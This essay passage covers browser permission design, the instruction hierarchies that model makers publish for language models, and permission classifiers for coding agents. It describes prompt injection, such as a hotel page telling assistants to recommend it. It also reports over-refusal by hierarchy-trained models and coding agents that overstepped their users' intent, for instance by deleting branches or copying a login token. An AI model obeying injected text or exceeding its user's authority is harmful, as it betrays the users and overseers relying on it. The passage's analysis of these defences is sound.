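Chrome's autoplay rule lets a site play media without the user's express permission if the user often listens there. Under the notification rule, Chrome revokes a permission that the user did grant, because the user seldom visits the site. Mistakes under the notification rule are easier to correct, although overriding an explicit choice may seem more presumptuous.

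Suppose Chrome treated daily visits to a newspaper's site as consent to share the reader's location. A reader who would have refused might never find out, and couldn't get the information back once the newspaper had stored it. If Chrome wrongly revokes the newspaper's permission to send notifications, the reader gets a notice and can restore it. Letting sites play sound based on engagement is tolerable mainly because unwanted sound does little harm and is easy to stop.

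Sites also have a reason to inflate any score that earns them something. A site can keep up its autoplay score with videos that nobody asked for, but if it inflates its engagement score to escape the notification rule, it only keeps a permission the user had already given it. The notification rule also uses more relevant evidence. Weeks of ignored messages bear directly on whether someone wants more of them, while reading a newspaper every day is weak evidence of whether the reader wants it to know where they are.

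But a user can undo a removal only after noticing it. About half the people in Google's survey had not noticed the quiet prompt. Someone who depends on flood alerts may also miss the removal notice, and learn of the removal when an alert doesn't arrive. Users can't lift a push limit, because Google applies it on its servers, but that limit only delays messages.

Chrome can remove a site's notification permission if the site repeatedly sends notifications that Chrome flags as suspicious, but it exempts sites above a certain engagement score to avoid mistakes. The exemption would also cover a site the user visits often that criminals had taken over.

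### Buttons that carry permission

Engagement is thus a poor basis for sharing a camera or a location, and an ordinary click is not much better, since the site decides what the user thinks they are clicking. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed that the operating system, rather than the app, draw the button for actions such as taking a photo. People who want to take a photo in an app already press a camera button, so a permission prompt afterwards is redundant. In the researchers' design, pressing the button both takes the photo and gives the app permission to take it.

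In their prototype, the system takes the picture at once and hands it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't delay the picture until the phone is pointing at something else. For a video or a map, the permission lasts until the user presses the button again or closes the app.

The design depends on the app being unable to disguise the button. The app can choose where to put the button, but can't draw on it or generate clicks on it. The button works only if it is opaque, completely visible, and has been in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which prevents an app from slipping it under a finger that is already moving. An app that makes a fake button gets no access from it, because only the system's own button grants access.

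Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that only five needed permanent access to resources such as text messages. The rest could work with access tied to a button press or to a schedule the user had set. Of 186 people surveyed, 52% believed that apps already got access only through user actions like these, and 68% wanted them to, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington (2018).

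The researchers conceded that a malicious app could still trick people, for example by building a game of noughts and crosses out of location buttons. They still thought the buttons were better than prompts, which people learn to click through, and noted that such a blatant trick would expose the app's maker to legal action.

### Apple and Mozilla object

Google proposed a similar button for the web in 2023, as an HTML element called "permission" that a site could set to request the camera, the microphone or the location. W3C's *Permission Element* (2023), the minutes of a meeting of browser makers, describes the aim as moving from "developer push" to "user pull". Less intrusive prompts had worked poorly when people did want a feature. Google had tried replacing the location prompt with a small label in the address bar, but the grant rate fell from 20% to under 1%, so Google dropped the design.

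Clicking the new button darkened the page and opened the browser's own prompt in the middle of the screen, where the user was already looking. The user still had to grant the permission in that prompt. A user who had refused could click the button again later to reverse the decision, instead of having to find the right menu in the browser.

Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla asked what a browser-controlled button added to an ordinary button that triggers a prompt. Google's Marian Harbach answered that the site would not control the new button's text. VanderSloot also objected to treating acceptance as a measure of success, since a prompt that people refuse may be working as intended. Harbach agreed and said the purpose was to ask at the right time.

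Theresa O'Connor of Apple preferred a separate control for each capability, like the existing browser file picker, which gives a site only the files the user chooses. She expected sites to avoid a button they couldn't restyle. She also disliked Google's idea of leaving "never" out of the prompt, because she sometimes triggered prompts on purpose to choose it.

Google tested the element on real sites starting with Chrome 126 in 2024. The minutes of W3C's *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024) report that, in Google's early results, the rate at which people managed to reverse an earlier decision rose by 250%, grant rates did not fall, and one-time grants increased. Even so, in June 2025, Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* (2025) listed Mozilla's position as "Negative" and that of WebKit, Safari's engine, as "Oppose".

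By then, Google had revised its proposal, focusing it on buttons that start the use of the camera, microphone or location. Mozilla liked this focus, and liked that people could undo an earlier refusal by clicking the button again. But once permission had been granted, Mozilla wanted a click to do something useful, such as update the location, rather than withdraw the permission. It also suggested separate camera, microphone and location elements. Google later replaced the general element with one for each capability, much as O'Connor had preferred. By November 2025, Chromium's developers listed Mozilla as positive about the location button, though WebKit had still taken no position.

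### The geolocation button

Chrome 144 introduced the geolocation element in January 2026. After the user clicks its button and, if prompted, grants permission, the browser passes the location straight to the page. Google's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) sets out what a site may do to the button's appearance. The site can choose the colours, but the text and background must be opaque and have a contrast ratio of at least 3:1. The browser limits how large or small the button and its text can be. A site can move the button or scale it in proportion, but not stretch or tilt it.

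Chrome enforces these limits by correcting some values and disabling the button for others. For example, it changes a negative margin, which could pull other content over the button, to zero, but it disables a button with poor contrast until the site fixes it. Under Vogelheim's draft specification, *The HTML Permission Elements*, the browser also disables a button that is partly covered or out of view. The button stays disabled for half a second after the site uncovers, moves or first adds it.

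Chrome can more safely offer to reverse an earlier refusal when someone clicks the geolocation button, because the button is visible and legible, and the browser chooses the words that say it is about location. An ordinary click may mean only that the person was frustrated with a slow page. If any click could bring back a blocked prompt, sites would use it to pester everyone who had said no.

The site still controls the rest of the page, so it could write "Press below to prove you are human" above the button. The browser's prompt then gives the user a second chance to notice the deception. A fake button can't obtain a location, but one participant in the 2023 meeting observed that a site could draw a fake control that only appears to stop location sharing.

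The styling rules remain the main point of dispute. Marcos Cáceres of Apple, who edits the web's geolocation standard, called them seemingly arbitrary and hard to implement, according to W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2025), though he praised the way the button lets people recover from mistakes. He expected the idea to "fall apart" under the competing demands of security and design. Strict rules make it harder for sites to disguise the button, but they may also lead sites to keep their own buttons and the old prompts, which Chrome still allows.

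### What the partners measured

Google's *Rethink web permissions* (2025) published good results reported by three partner companies that tested the earlier, general element. The companies supplied their own figures and used different methods.

| Company | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, video calls | All desktop Chrome users, before and after the change | 46.9% fewer failures to turn on the camera or microphone |
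| Immobiliare.it, Italian property site | New location process against the old one | 20% more successful attempts to share a location |
| ZapImóveis, Brazilian property site | Test on a subset of users | 54.4% of users who had earlier refused now granted access |

Zoom changed the page for everyone at once, so anything else that changed in the same period could have affected its figure. ZapImóveis ran an A/B test, a sounder method, but the published result doesn't include a rate for users who didn't get the button. Only 4.3% of people who had trouble with the standard prompt the first time went on to share their location through the button. ZapImóveis also found that people took slightly longer to grant permission at first, while in Google's own early results decisions took 25–30% less time.

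The results are strongest for people who had refused permission and later wanted the feature. They previously had to search the browser's settings, so a button on the page plausibly helped many of them. But all three companies counted successful access, the measure VanderSloot had questioned, and none reported how many people later regretted sharing their camera or location.

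## 2024–2026: Written rules on whom an AI agent serves

A site has to call one of the browser's functions to request anything, but a language model receives everything as text. The booking assistant gets the travel company's standing instructions, the customer's question and the contents of the hotels' pages in one sequence, with markers showing where each part begins. Early chat models often gave these parts equal weight, so a sentence on a hotel's page could override the travel company's instructions.

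Since 2024, model makers have trained models to rank the sources of their instructions, and have published the rankings. W3C started instead with the duties that software owes to the person it acts for on the web. The two approaches lead to the same result for the hotels' pages but can lead to different results for the travel company.

### The instruction hierarchy of 2024

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program, even a stranger's, with the full powers of the operating system. Operating systems had solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers wanted to do the same for instructions. They gave the highest priority to the developer's standing instructions (the system message), followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and whatever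 its tools returned, such as search results.

A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If a user tells a developer's car salesman bot to "use spanish", the bot should switch to Spanish. If the user orders it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the order, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue. The researchers treated a request to explain the Navier–Stokes equation the same way because it had nothing to do with selling cars. A developer who described a narrow job therefore implicitly ruled out unrelated requests.

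The researchers used language models to generate training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into "write a poem," "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines." They placed these pieces at different levels of the ranking and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

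For web pages, the researchers also trained a second model, by trial and error, to write sentences that would mislead the first, and planted these in search results. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the planted sentences. In this version, they had the model ignore every instruction on a web page, although they recognised that some, such as "Click here" beside a basketball score, are harmless and useful.

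They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, against a copy that had the same general training but none of these examples. Resistance to attack improved most, by 63%, against users who tried to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of the training, including attempts to extract a password and injections through tools other than the browser. General knowledge didn't suffer. But the trained model refused harmless requests more often in two tests, one of ordinary questions about the system message and one of innocent requests worded like attacks.

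Writing the ranking into the system message without the training worked much less well. Wallace and colleagues thought a powerful attack would probably succeed even against a trained model. A browser enforces its origin rule with ordinary code, which gives the same result every time, whereas training only makes the right result more likely.

### OpenAI's chain of command

Wallace and colleagues gave the model maker no level of its own, but OpenAI put itself at the top in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition sorts instructions into six levels, with higher levels overriding lower ones (OpenAI, 2025).

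| Level | Source | Example for the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Give no help with serious crimes |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a message to the model | Follow extra rules for younger users |
| Developer | The deploying developer | Keep to travel and promote the company's hotels |
| User | The person using the product | Find the cheapest room |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | Avoid swearing, unless the context calls for it |
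| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, images and the model's own messages | A hotel's page |

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

To apply the ranking, the model first collects everything that might be an instruction and gives each item the level of its source. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, or that a later message at the same level replaces. If the customer raises a limit of 150 euros a night to 200, the model applies the new limit. Material with no authority can gain some only if a higher-level instruction grants it. For example, the customer could ask the assistant to follow the steps on a hotel's cancellation page.

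OpenAI deliberately gives many of its own rules low priority so that developers and users can override them. In March 2026, it explained that someone who asks the model for a comic insult should normally get one, because the request outranks a default against abuse. But neither developers nor users can override the rule against helping with a bomb.

OpenAI gives developers wide latitude, reasoning that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose customers in an open market. This is persuasive for restrictions that customers notice. If the booking assistant refuses to discuss trains, they can go to a competitor. It is much less persuasive for instructions about which hotels to favour, because a customer who pays 30 euros a night too much may never find out. OpenAI itself points out that users may not know the developer's instructions, or even that they exist, and that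 the developer's goals may differ from theirs.

OpenAI holds its own consumer products to stricter terms. In ChatGPT, it promises users transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour and says that customisation will never override any principle above the guideline level. It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it, since the terms may not make sense for every product. A customer of the travel company therefore has weaker assurances than a ChatGPT user, even if both use the same model.

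Some limits still apply to everyone. Developers may give a model a point of view but may not pass off a hidden agenda as neutral, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which describes an earlier edition of the spec. Under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI also commits its models to putting the user's benefit before its own revenue. Without this rule, OpenAI's place at the top would let it do to everyone what the travel company might do to its own customers.

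### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI arranged the new edition around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as a guide for situations that no instruction covers.

A model that tries to follow a person's intent and remembers past conversations can guess what the person wants and act on the guess. Browsers faced this problem with engagement scores. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's current rules, a preference the model infers can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If a customer has always chosen expensive hotels but today asks for the cheapest, the assistant should look for the cheapest. The model also should not treat a single request as a standing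 preference unless the user says it is one.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically asks before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. The user's standing instruction covers the payment, but new bank details are a common sign of fraud, and a wrong transfer is hard to reverse.

The new edition also has a section on human oversight. A model should report signs that it or its overseers have gone wrong, and should not resist correction or shutdown. It should not delegate a forbidden act to another agent. It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Mowshowitz welcomed this section, but regretted that OpenAI had moved its general rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He also thought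 many of the new examples were too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on ranks and more on comparisons with human working relationships. Under its January 2026 constitution, Claude should treat the developer who deploys it roughly as an employee treats a trusted manager, and should treat a user roughly as a trusted adult member of the public. Anthropic has the most authority of the three kinds of principal, and users can adjust Claude's behaviour where the developer allows it.

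Claude should follow many instructions without hearing the reasons, as a good employee does. In Anthropic's example, an airline tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. The airline probably wants to avoid seeming to predict delays, though out of context the instruction might look like withholding something travellers need. Claude should therefore comply, and tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject. Developers get less benefit of the doubt when their instructions could do more harm.

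A developer may also limit Claude to certain tasks, give it another name and personality, or have it keep the standing instructions confidential. The developer may let users change some of these settings, but can't give them more trust than the developer has.

What a developer may not do is turn Claude against the people using it. Whatever the developer's instructions, Claude should by default:

- tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere
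- give basic safety information or point to the emergency services when someone's life is at risk
- not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely wants to know
- take no part in clearly illegal acts against users, such as collecting their data without authorisation
- not deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or manipulate them, for example with false urgency

The list distinguishes between limiting an assistant's help and using the assistant against users. The travel company can have Claude discuss only the company's own hotels, but it can't have Claude say that one room is left when there are 40.

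These protections let a user's interests override a developer's instructions on some points, so Anthropic's ordering isn't a strict hierarchy. OpenAI's fixed levels are easier to apply and test. Anthropic's comparison with an employee gives more guidance in unforeseen cases, but it requires the model to judge whether an odd instruction has a legitimate business reason, and a dishonest developer can always make one up.

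Instructions in third-party material, such as a hotel's email, have no authority over Claude, but Claude should take their presence into account, perhaps by warning the customer. OpenAI's lowest level of authority has much the same effect.

Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits Anthropic with being open that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users and developers. He objects that the constitution is brief and abstract about the more specific guidelines Anthropic may add, and doesn't explain how these rank against one another. On precedence, Anthropic would answer that its authority serves mainly to let it oversee and correct the model through its official decision-making processes. That is a good reason to put Anthropic first on safety, but not on commercial questions such as whose hotel an agent should recommend.

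*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found that other developers around the world had begun to publish similar documents, with little independent guidance on how to do it. The documents also change quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another update in August 2026, ten weeks before the October one. A travel company that builds an assistant on another company's model may see the limits on its instructions change several times a year.

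### Whether models keep to the rankings

A published ranking describes what the model maker wants. OpenAI writes in both the 2025 and 2026 editions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March 2026 it released tests to measure the gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes them as covering the whole Spec, from conflicting instructions to tone.

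Researchers outside OpenAI had already tested how well models followed the ranking. In 2025, Zhang, Li and colleagues published IHEval, a benchmark of 3,538 examples in nine tasks. Instructions from different sources agreed in some examples and conflicted in others, so the difference in scores showed how much the conflicts hurt performance. Every model did sharply worse when instructions conflicted. The best model with openly available weights resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

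Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the 48% is a poor guide to how an assistant built today would perform. The comparison between agreeing and conflicting instructions remains useful because it shows that a model can follow instructions well but choose badly between conflicting ones, so a developer can't infer the second ability from the first.

Longer rankings also need more testing. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method for training five levels, and reports that no earlier published method went beyond three or four or tested every pair of levels against each other. With *k* levels there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs that can conflict, so three levels have three and five have ten. A test of only conflicts between users and developers would miss nine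 of the ten. The training penalty in this method also depends on how serious a violation is, since a web page that overrides the model maker's safety rules does more damage than one that overrides a default about style.

### W3C's three duties

W3C's *User Agents*, a note of 22 October 2026, does not rank instructions, because W3C holds that an agent serves only its user. The note's definition of user agents includes search engines, voice assistants and AI systems that act on websites for a person. W3C holds that every user agent owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty.

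Protection covers what websites can do to the user and learn about her. A page should not be able to install software just because the user opened it. The agent should also reveal no more about the user than necessary. A booking assistant, for example, would give a hotel the guest's name and dates but not her reasons for travelling. If a site requests several permissions at once, the user must be able to grant some and refuse the rest.

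The duty of honesty requires an agent not only to avoid lying but also to explain what is happening in terms the user can understand, without euphemism, when the explanation is helpful. Between the August 2026 draft and the October note, W3C added a sentence that fits AI agents particularly well. When an agent transforms content or acts in ways the user can't easily observe, it should give "meaningful visibility" into its sources, its actions and their outcomes. Under this duty, the booking assistant should tell the user if it searched only four of 400 hotels.

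Loyalty means putting the user's interests ahead of everyone else's, including those of the company that makes the agent. It also means letting users leave, so an agent should not keep their passwords, bookmarks or history in a form they can't take to a competitor.

W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) allows a loyal agent to earn money. The August draft treated payment as compatible with loyalty "as long as that payment is fair and was agreed ahead of time". The October note drops both conditions and states instead that payment never changes whom the agent owes loyalty to, even if the user accepted the arrangement passively, as people do with a pre-installed default. The agent's maker can therefore accept payment more freely but can offer less in return. For example, a hotel could pay a commission to the maker of a booking assistant, but the maker could not let the commission decide which hotel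 the customer sees if another suited her better.

Copy protection is W3C's hard case because a browser that supports it will not help its own user copy a film, which looks like disloyalty. In about 2012, browser makers feared that film companies would allow their films only on other platforms with technical locks against copying. After negotiations, browsers adopted Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for sites to play locked video.

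W3C defends this by arguing that people sometimes gain from being able to bind themselves. A promise not to copy a film is worth little to the film's owner if nothing prevents copying. By blocking copying, the browser makes the promise credible, and the user gets the film. To be loyal to the user, such a commitment may restrict only her use of what she received, not her other data, settings or choices. She must also be able to give up the service and clear its data without further consequences. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant could agree to keep a hotel's members-only rate confidential, but not to stop looking at other hotels.

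W3C partly concedes an obvious weakness in this argument. Browser makers negotiated the bargain for users, who never took part in it, and many people think the result was a mistake. W3C replies that an agent that bargains badly has been disloyal only if it wasn't putting its users first. Loyalty then depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely check, particularly when the same company makes a browser and sells films.

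Like W3C's design principles, the note is not binding, and W3C does not endorse it. W3C also removed most uses of the word "must" between the draft and the final version. For example, it changed the wording that a user agent "must serve" its user's interests to "serves." The duties take effect only to the extent that standards, and the companies implementing those standards, put them into practice.

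### End users and fiduciary duties

W3C takes the principle behind its duties from RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, which Mark Nottingham wrote for the Internet Architecture Board in August 2020. Engineers publish the Internet's technical standards as RFCs, but this one is informational and sets no standard. It advises those engineers to favour end users over other parties when their interests conflict.

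Nottingham gives the browser as a successful example, because it limits what each website can do, so people don't have to trust every site with everything on their computer. Since several companies make browsers that work with the same websites, people can switch fairly easily, which gives each company a reason to look after them. He contrasts this with household devices that work only with their manufacturer's own software.

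The booking assistant is more like those devices than like a browser. The customer can't replace the travel company's assistant with a more loyal one and keep the company's stock and prices. She can only leave the company or send her own agent to its website.

Robin Berjon, who later co-edited the W3C document that the three duties come from, went further in *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents* (2021). A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first, usually because the client depends on the fiduciary and can't easily check the work. Berjon argued that people have much the same relationship with their browsers. The case is stronger for an AI agent, which may read a hundred pages and report on three, because the user can't easily check what it left out.

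Lina Khan and David Pozen had already criticized a related proposal for social media companies in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from advertising that users would rather do without, so a second duty to users would create a conflict the directors could not honestly resolve. The objection is weaker for a product that users pay for, but it applies fully to a free booking assistant funded by commissions.

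### Three demands on one booking assistant

Suppose the customer asks the travel company's assistant for the cheapest suitable room in Lisbon for three nights. The company owns a hotel there that charges 140 euros a night, and has told the assistant to promote it. An independent hotel charges 110 euros for a similar room with the same free cancellation. A third charges 125, and its page contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend it.

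All the rules treat the third hotel the same way. The assistant may use the price on the page but should ignore the line about recommendations. If that hotel's room had been the cheapest, the assistant should still have said so.

The company's demand is harder because it is an instruction from a principal, and OpenAI's ranking places it above the customer's. But rank matters only when the assistant can't satisfy both, and here it can. It could present the company's hotel first, with its advantages, and then say that the cheapest room is elsewhere for 110 euros, which would save the customer 90 euros. The outcome depends on exactly what the company has told the assistant to do.

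| The company's instruction | Under the model makers' rules | Under W3C's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Show our hotel first, with cheaper ones below | Allowed | Doubtful, since the order serves the company |
| Offer only our hotels, and tell customers so | Allowed | Allowed if this part of the service is clearly the company's own |
| Search other hotels, but hide any that cost less | Not if the answer implies that 140 euros is the lowest price | Not allowed |
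| Say that our hotel is the cheapest | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The third instruction causes the most trouble because it looks like an ordinary restriction. Developers may restrict what an assistant discusses, and leaving out a hotel is not in itself a lie. But the customer asked for the cheapest room, so if the assistant offers one without comment, she will assume it is the cheapest. The assistant could stay within the model makers' rules by telling her that it can't compare prices with other hotels. The company would probably dislike that answer because it would send her to a price comparison site.

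#### The case for the customer

The strongest reason to put the customer first is that she can't see the assistant's instructions. When a shop puts its own brand at eye level, she can still look at the lower shelves, but an assistant that reads the pages for her chooses which options she sees. She has also told it her budget and dates, useful sales information that a buyer would normally keep private.

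A final check before payment doesn't solve this. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets ChatGPT pay for things such as hotel bookings. The user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. This protects users well against payments they didn't want, but it would not help the customer in Lisbon, who would see a correct total of 420 euros and nothing about the room for 330.

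Browser history supports the same view. Netscape's browser still had no pop-up blocker after the programmers whose code it used had built one. Software tends to favour whoever decides what goes into it, unless rules or competitors prevent this.

#### The case for the company

The counterargument is that the travel company runs the assistant openly, under its own name and at its own expense. Nobody expects a hotel receptionist to recommend the cheaper hotel across the street. A customer who opens a company's chat box knows, or can easily guess, that the company wants to sell her something. If every business had to give impartial advice about its competitors, few would offer an assistant, and customers would lose help with bookings, changes and refunds that involves no conflict of interest.

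Businesses also need to know that their assistants will keep following their instructions. A company that is responsible for what its assistant promises can't let customers talk the assistant into offering a room for one dollar. Wallace and colleagues designed their ranking partly to prevent this. W3C's duties don't cover it, because a browser never makes offers on anyone's behalf.

W3C lets the company serve its own interests more than its language about loyalty suggests. An application can contain parts that are user agents and parts that are not. Parts that clearly show only the application's own content may act for its owner, provided users know what to expect from each part. If the distinction isn't clear enough, for example because nothing indicates when outside content is on the screen, the duties of a user agent apply to the whole application. An assistant that sells only the company's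 own rooms could therefore act as the company's salesperson. Once it opens other hotels' websites for the customer, it is a user agent in W3C's sense, at least for that part of its work.

#### Where the line falls

This distinction is hard to draw in a chat. A browser has an address bar and a visible border between its own buttons and the page, but an assistant presents the company's offer and its own findings from other websites in the same voice, often in the same sentence. To keep them apart, it would have to state which hotels belong to the company and how widely it searched.

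With that disclosure, most of the conflict disappears. The company can promote its hotel as much as it likes, and the customer can discount the praise. Her request for the cheapest room has a factual answer, and the company's right to direct its own assistant is a poor reason to give her a false one. The remaining dispute is over how much the company may leave unsaid. The model makers let the company narrow the assistant's job, while W3C would hold the assistant to the customer's interests whenever it uses the web for her.

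The parties' roles also change if the customer sends her own agent to the travel company's website. The company is then a third party, like the hotels, and its instruction to promote its own rooms has no more authority than the line on the third hotel's page.

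## 2025–2026: Approval prompts for agents and the classifiers that replace them

Ranking instructions determines whom an agent should obey, but not whether a particular action matches what that person meant. A programmer who tells an agent to "clean up old branches" has the right to give that instruction, yet the agent may delete versions of the code that colleagues still need. Makers of coding agents met this problem early because their agents run commands on the user's computer. They used approval prompts, which show the user one proposed action and wait for permission.

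In 2026, Anthropic found that users were approving nearly all of these prompts and that many had worked out how to stop seeing them. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced permission classifiers, models that review an agent's proposed actions in the user's place.

### Why coding agents ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before running most commands or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from Anthropic's internal log that show why. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a remote server. Another copied an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but did more than the user intended.

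An agent's approval prompts are harder to answer than a browser's. A website requests a capability from a short list, whereas an agent may propose any command the computer can run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The paper examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user the command but not its effect on the files, and in 80 the user had switched the prompts off.

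### What users did with the prompts

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of an agent's commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so neither figure proves that people had stopped reading the prompts.

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, so people do disagree with the agent when it shows them something they can judge. But someone may reject a plan just to change a detail, so the gap doesn't show how many commands people should have refused.

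Users' settings are stronger evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command, and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

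Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

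About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers are self-reported and may overstate how careful people are.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments. The typical submission stayed the same size, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was sound, but the drop in comments also suggests they checked it less.

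### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To test attention to approval prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, where Claude Code asked for approval as usual. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the prompt.

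The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and human approval would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and it requires a prompt at every step. People caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some of the commands it missed may have looked less alarming to everyone.

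The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of their poor performance, since they missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Many may have assumed from the first prompt that nothing could go wrong in a test environment.

### How the classifier decides

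Anthropic calls the arrangement "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code takes each proposed action through these steps, with some exceptions:

1. If the action matches a rule the user has written to allow it, forbid it or ask about it, Claude Code follows that rule. It ignores rules so broad that they would let any code run.
2. If the action only reads information or edits a file in the project folder, Claude Code allows it.
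3. Claude Code sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Edits in the project folder skip the classifier because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them.

As Anthropic first described it, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick check that outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the action again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so the second stage adds little overhead.

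The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. An agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and a prompt injection on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier performed worse when Anthropic included the omitted material, but without it the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If an agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

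Much of the classifier's job is deciding what the user has agreed to. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If someone says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, since the job might belong to a colleague. To authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one push.

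Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that its ordinary rules would allow. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a rule in the settings.

When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode turns back on. If nobody is there to ask, as in an overnight run, the action stays blocked and the agent continues without it.

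### How often it is wrong

Anthropic tested the original classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first stage, a quick check, would have wrongly blocked 8.5% on its own. The second stage removed most of those mistakes but also raised the share of dangerous actions the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

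The 17% estimate is rough because it rests on about nine misses among 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to force-push.

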